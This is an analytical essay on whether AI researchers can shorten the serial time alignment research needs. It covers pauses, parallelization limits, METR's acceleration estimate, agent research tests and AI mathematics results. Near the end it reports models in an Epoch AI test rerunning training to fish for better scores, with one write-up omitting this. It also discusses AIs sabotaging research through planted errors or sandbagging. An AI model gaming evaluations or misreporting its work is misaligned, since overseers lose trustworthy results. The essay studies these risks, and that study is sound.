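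Pauses of the same length can allow very different research. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), defends a pause in which one company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow its example. Such a company keeps its best models and gains people to study them. Moving staff can't shorten a chain of steps that must happen in order, but it would make each month of the pause more productive if alignment research is held back by a lack of experiments.

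Governments would find this harder to arrange than a single company would. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that an international regime is harder to design if it must allow alignment research and approve further steps as well as stop progress. Countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to judge one another's systems. A plain ban avoids some of these problems but may give researchers less to study.

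### Experiments or new concepts

Who is right depends on what kind of work remains. If it is mostly experiments on existing systems, Amodei and Alexander have good reason to want the extra time when the systems are most capable, and researchers might achieve a great deal in a year or two. Adding researchers would also help, since even Soares considers observation the easiest part of alignment to divide among people. If the work is mostly a search for new concepts, as Soares believes, the years before the brink count as much as the years at it. A plan that reaches the brink sooner in order to spend a few months there would then lose more time than it gains.

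The distinction isn't always clear, because new concepts often come from unexpected observations. Researchers may need to see how a more capable AI fails before they can form the right idea about it. Building that AI would then be one step in the sequence of research, and halting before it was built would postpone the later steps rather than give people time to finish them. Researchers would need the halt to come afterward, when they could use the time to think about what they had seen. But the system they need to observe may already be too dangerous to build.

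Present models allow a partial test of the two views. If methods developed on one generation keep working on more capable ones, that favours the experimental view. If the old methods fail on each new generation in ways that nobody predicted, Soares's view becomes more plausible. Even a long run of successes would leave some doubt, because a superintelligence might be the first system able to defeat the methods without anyone noticing.

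## The objection that AI researchers can replace calendar time

Even if alignment needs new concepts, AI systems may be able to find them in place of people. AI companies say they are building systems that can do research, and fast enough ones would shorten even the 25-year chunks in Soares's toy model.

### More researchers and faster ones

A company with enough chips can run a million copies of an AI model. This adds workers, but it doesn't shorten a chain of research steps that must be done in order. Each copy may also work faster than a person, which would shorten the chain.

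Katja Grace defended faster economic growth in her 2013 reply to Yudkowsky, although she was not writing about AI researchers. She argued that if the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, because things like driverless cars free up hours for other work. One person can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have shared, so a researcher in effect lives and works for longer before someone new has to start from ignorance. Grace concluded that growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, and that it should help the projects that are hardest to divide among people.

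How much a chain shrinks depends on what it contains. Suppose, with numbers that are not Grace's, that a chain takes 25 years at human speed, and that 5 of those years go on experiments and human checking that nobody can hurry. If AI researchers do the other 20 years of work at s times human speed, the chain takes

5 + 20/s years

The research would take 15 years at twice human speed, 7 at ten times, and 5.2 at a hundred times, and no speed could bring it below 5.

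The checking may not have to delay the research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith suggests that humans could evaluate the work as AI systems produce it and step in only when they find a problem. If 3 of the 5 fixed years are checking that can run alongside the research, the seven-year chain takes about four years. But an error found late may ruin everything the AI researchers have since built on it.

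### Limits on a large AI workforce

Most models of AI improving itself rely on growth in the number of AI researchers rather than in their speed. Trammell points out that these models assume doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. He finds this implausible because a second team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing. Progress also depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is one example.

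More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten any single experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Copies of one model tend to share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

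He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's logs without years of training. This could bring a large one-time gain, though not an unlimited one. After that, he describes three possible cases:

- If parallelization technology improves as fast as the supply of researchers grows, progress explodes as the usual models predict.
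- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still comes but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, research speeds up without accelerating indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same period, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work.

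Shared biases would especially hinder alignment research if Soares is right that fields advance when newcomers replace bad concepts. A million copies of one model could resemble a field that never gets newcomers. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter an artificial network far more freely than a brain.

All these limits apply to capabilities research too, so what matters is which field speeds up more. Let D again be the serial depth of the remaining alignment work and L the years left before dangerous AI at the present pace. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by a and of capabilities research by c, alignment finishes in time when

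D/a ≤ L/c

In Soares's example, alignment takes 25 years (D) and dangerous AI arrives after 26 (L). If both fields double their speed, alignment takes 12.5 years and dangerous AI arrives after 13, so the researchers still finish in time, but by six months instead of a year. If capabilities research doubles its speed and alignment research speeds up only 1.5 times, alignment is finished more than three and a half years too late. If L is 5 rather than 26, alignment research has to speed up five times as much as capabilities research to finish in time.

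### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed study of c is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause it.

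The public evidence for this conclusion is limited. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement is an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would count against Trammell's limits taking effect soon, but Anthropic also redacted the bottleneck analysis, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

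METR's figures also cover only one side of the comparison. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that staff would currently have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, with wide uncertainty. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so staff must work four to nine times as fast. Cotra's estimate is higher because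 ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She adds that Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. This is the effect Grace described, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already named it "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration means that AI helps a company as much as if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. Writing in April 2026, the author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold acceleration.

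Cotra's tenfold figure comes from a simple model, not a measurement. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times, but such reports can mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

### What AI agents do on their own

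These speed-ups come from people working with AI. AI systems that had to run a whole project by themselves have produced much weaker results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that didn't improve performance.

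Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but that didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of them by partly rebuilding the human method, but it still fell short. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on their own questions. But the grading was probably more expert than ordinary peer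 review, since these authors knew exactly what an answer would require.

Agents don't do well at choosing research questions, either. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own topics and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality.

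Choosing and sharpening questions may be what alignment needs most. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, divides the work into carrying out specified tasks, open-ended technical research, turning vague worries into precise questions, and judging which directions matter. He expected AI to take over nearly all of the specified tasks relevant to alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. But three of the five research programmes he considered said they had not yet found the right precise questions. For instance, it is hard to define deception by an AI precisely enough to be sure that a test measures it. He expected AI to help with this kind of work by a factor of about two, with no sudden leap for 18 months.

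If Africa is right, AI takes over the part of alignment research that was already easiest to divide among people, and the remaining steps still move at close to human speed. Capabilities research also needs good questions, but its researchers can more often tell from a rising score whether they have found one. However, Africa admits the evidence on precise questions is thin, and says that what looks like good research taste might turn out to be something AI can reach by searching.

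However, faster researchers could speed up theory more than capabilities research, because theory needs few experiments. In Cotra's model, staff who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress, because experiments use computing power, which has not grown any faster. Faster researchers may therefore help theory most, even though extra people help it least by Soares's rule of thumb.

### Mathematics as a test

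One of Soares's readers named mathematics and theory as among the most serial things people do. If serial work has to take many calendar years, mathematics should have resisted AI for longer than most fields. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post by djbinder (2026) on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. It counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four.

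The most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it in November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a task that many copies of a model could easily share. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

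This is strong evidence that theory doesn't have to move at human speed, but weaker evidence that AI can supply missing concepts. Mathematicians had already stated these problems precisely, the Riemann hypothesis more than 160 years ago, and had spent the time since building concepts that AI systems learned in training. Djbinder's count therefore doesn't show how long the whole chain would take without that earlier work. Soares thinks alignment still lacks concepts of this kind.

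Terence Tao and 24 other mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal make a related distinction in their statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They object that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. This objection doesn't imply that AI can't produce understanding.

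Alignment might need less human understanding than the medallists want for mathematics. If researchers had a precise statement of what makes an AI safe and a proof that some system satisfied it, they could use the system without following every step of the proof. Alpöge's proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day, after several independent checks. But a computer can check only that a proof establishes a given statement. It can't check whether a definition of safety covers everything people care about, so an AI could satisfy the definition and still be unsafe.

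### Who checks the answers

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In some work, a single number measures progress, such as a model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science has no such number, but experiments and mathematics usually settle its disputes eventually. People can judge what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have often disagreed for a very long time. His main example is philosophy.

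He thinks a lot of alignment research is ordinary science, and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. He worries more about the conceptual part, because researchers need to recognise good work to train an AI to produce it, and they already disagree about which human alignment research is good. They can usually assume that a colleague is making an honest attempt, but an AI may have learned to produce whatever its evaluators like.

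The models in Epoch AI's test behaved this way. Owen and Bye report that both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although the models' own reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeated runs. The researchers caught this because they could inspect the runs and compare the scores with a known human result. They would have had much less evidence for judging a new theory of what it means for an AI to be honest.

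Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check. AI systems as good as top human experts at experimental alignment research could test ways of supervising other AIs and develop tools for seeing inside them. Those methods could then help people judge conceptual work. He also doubts that many concepts are impossible to test with experiments. Relativity, for example, was a new way of thinking about space and time, but astronomers could test its predictions. He expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to require some ideas that nobody can test in time, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researchers won't take major advances of that kind.

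An AI that secretly wants power could also sabotage its research by planting errors, or by holding back its best work while appearing to try its hardest. Planted errors are worse than careless ones because the AI would choose errors that its checkers are likely to miss. In a long chain of research, one such error could corrupt every later step. Carlsmith would rather use AIs that have no long-term goals of their own, or find ways to detect and prevent such scheming. If neither works, he would prefer a different plan, such as slowing AI development. He considers using untrustworthy AIs only as a temporary measure and mainly for experimental work, where people have better ways to check the results. That would leave the conceptual steps, which Soares expects to be the slow ones, to people or to AIs they have better reason to trust.

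### When the fast researchers arrive

Automating alignment research itself takes time. Carlsmith notes that the field is young, so it has few good examples to train an AI on and few experts to grade its work. Someone also has to build the tools and fix what goes wrong. The AI systems that can do the research may arrive only shortly before the ones that people can't control.

He does expect some interval between the two. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, so someone is likely to have such an AI for a while before control fails. If these AIs think at ten times human speed, an interval of six months allows five years of thinking, while one of six weeks allows little more than a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that its authors all shortened their forecasts after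 METR's assessment. They now think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers that it would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. These AI researchers would also speed up capabilities research, which would shorten the interval unless their owners held them back.

Carlsmith therefore thinks slowing capabilities research remains extremely important even after alignment research has been automated, because each month of delay allows more research when AI researchers work fast. If they think at ten times human speed, a one-year halt would give them ten years' worth of thinking, but still only one year for the experiments and checking that nobody can speed up. If a halt began before any of the 25-year chain in the earlier example was finished, people would need 25 years to complete it, and AI researchers would need seven. If the halt began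 before such AI researchers existed and prevented anyone from building them, people would have to complete the whole chain themselves.
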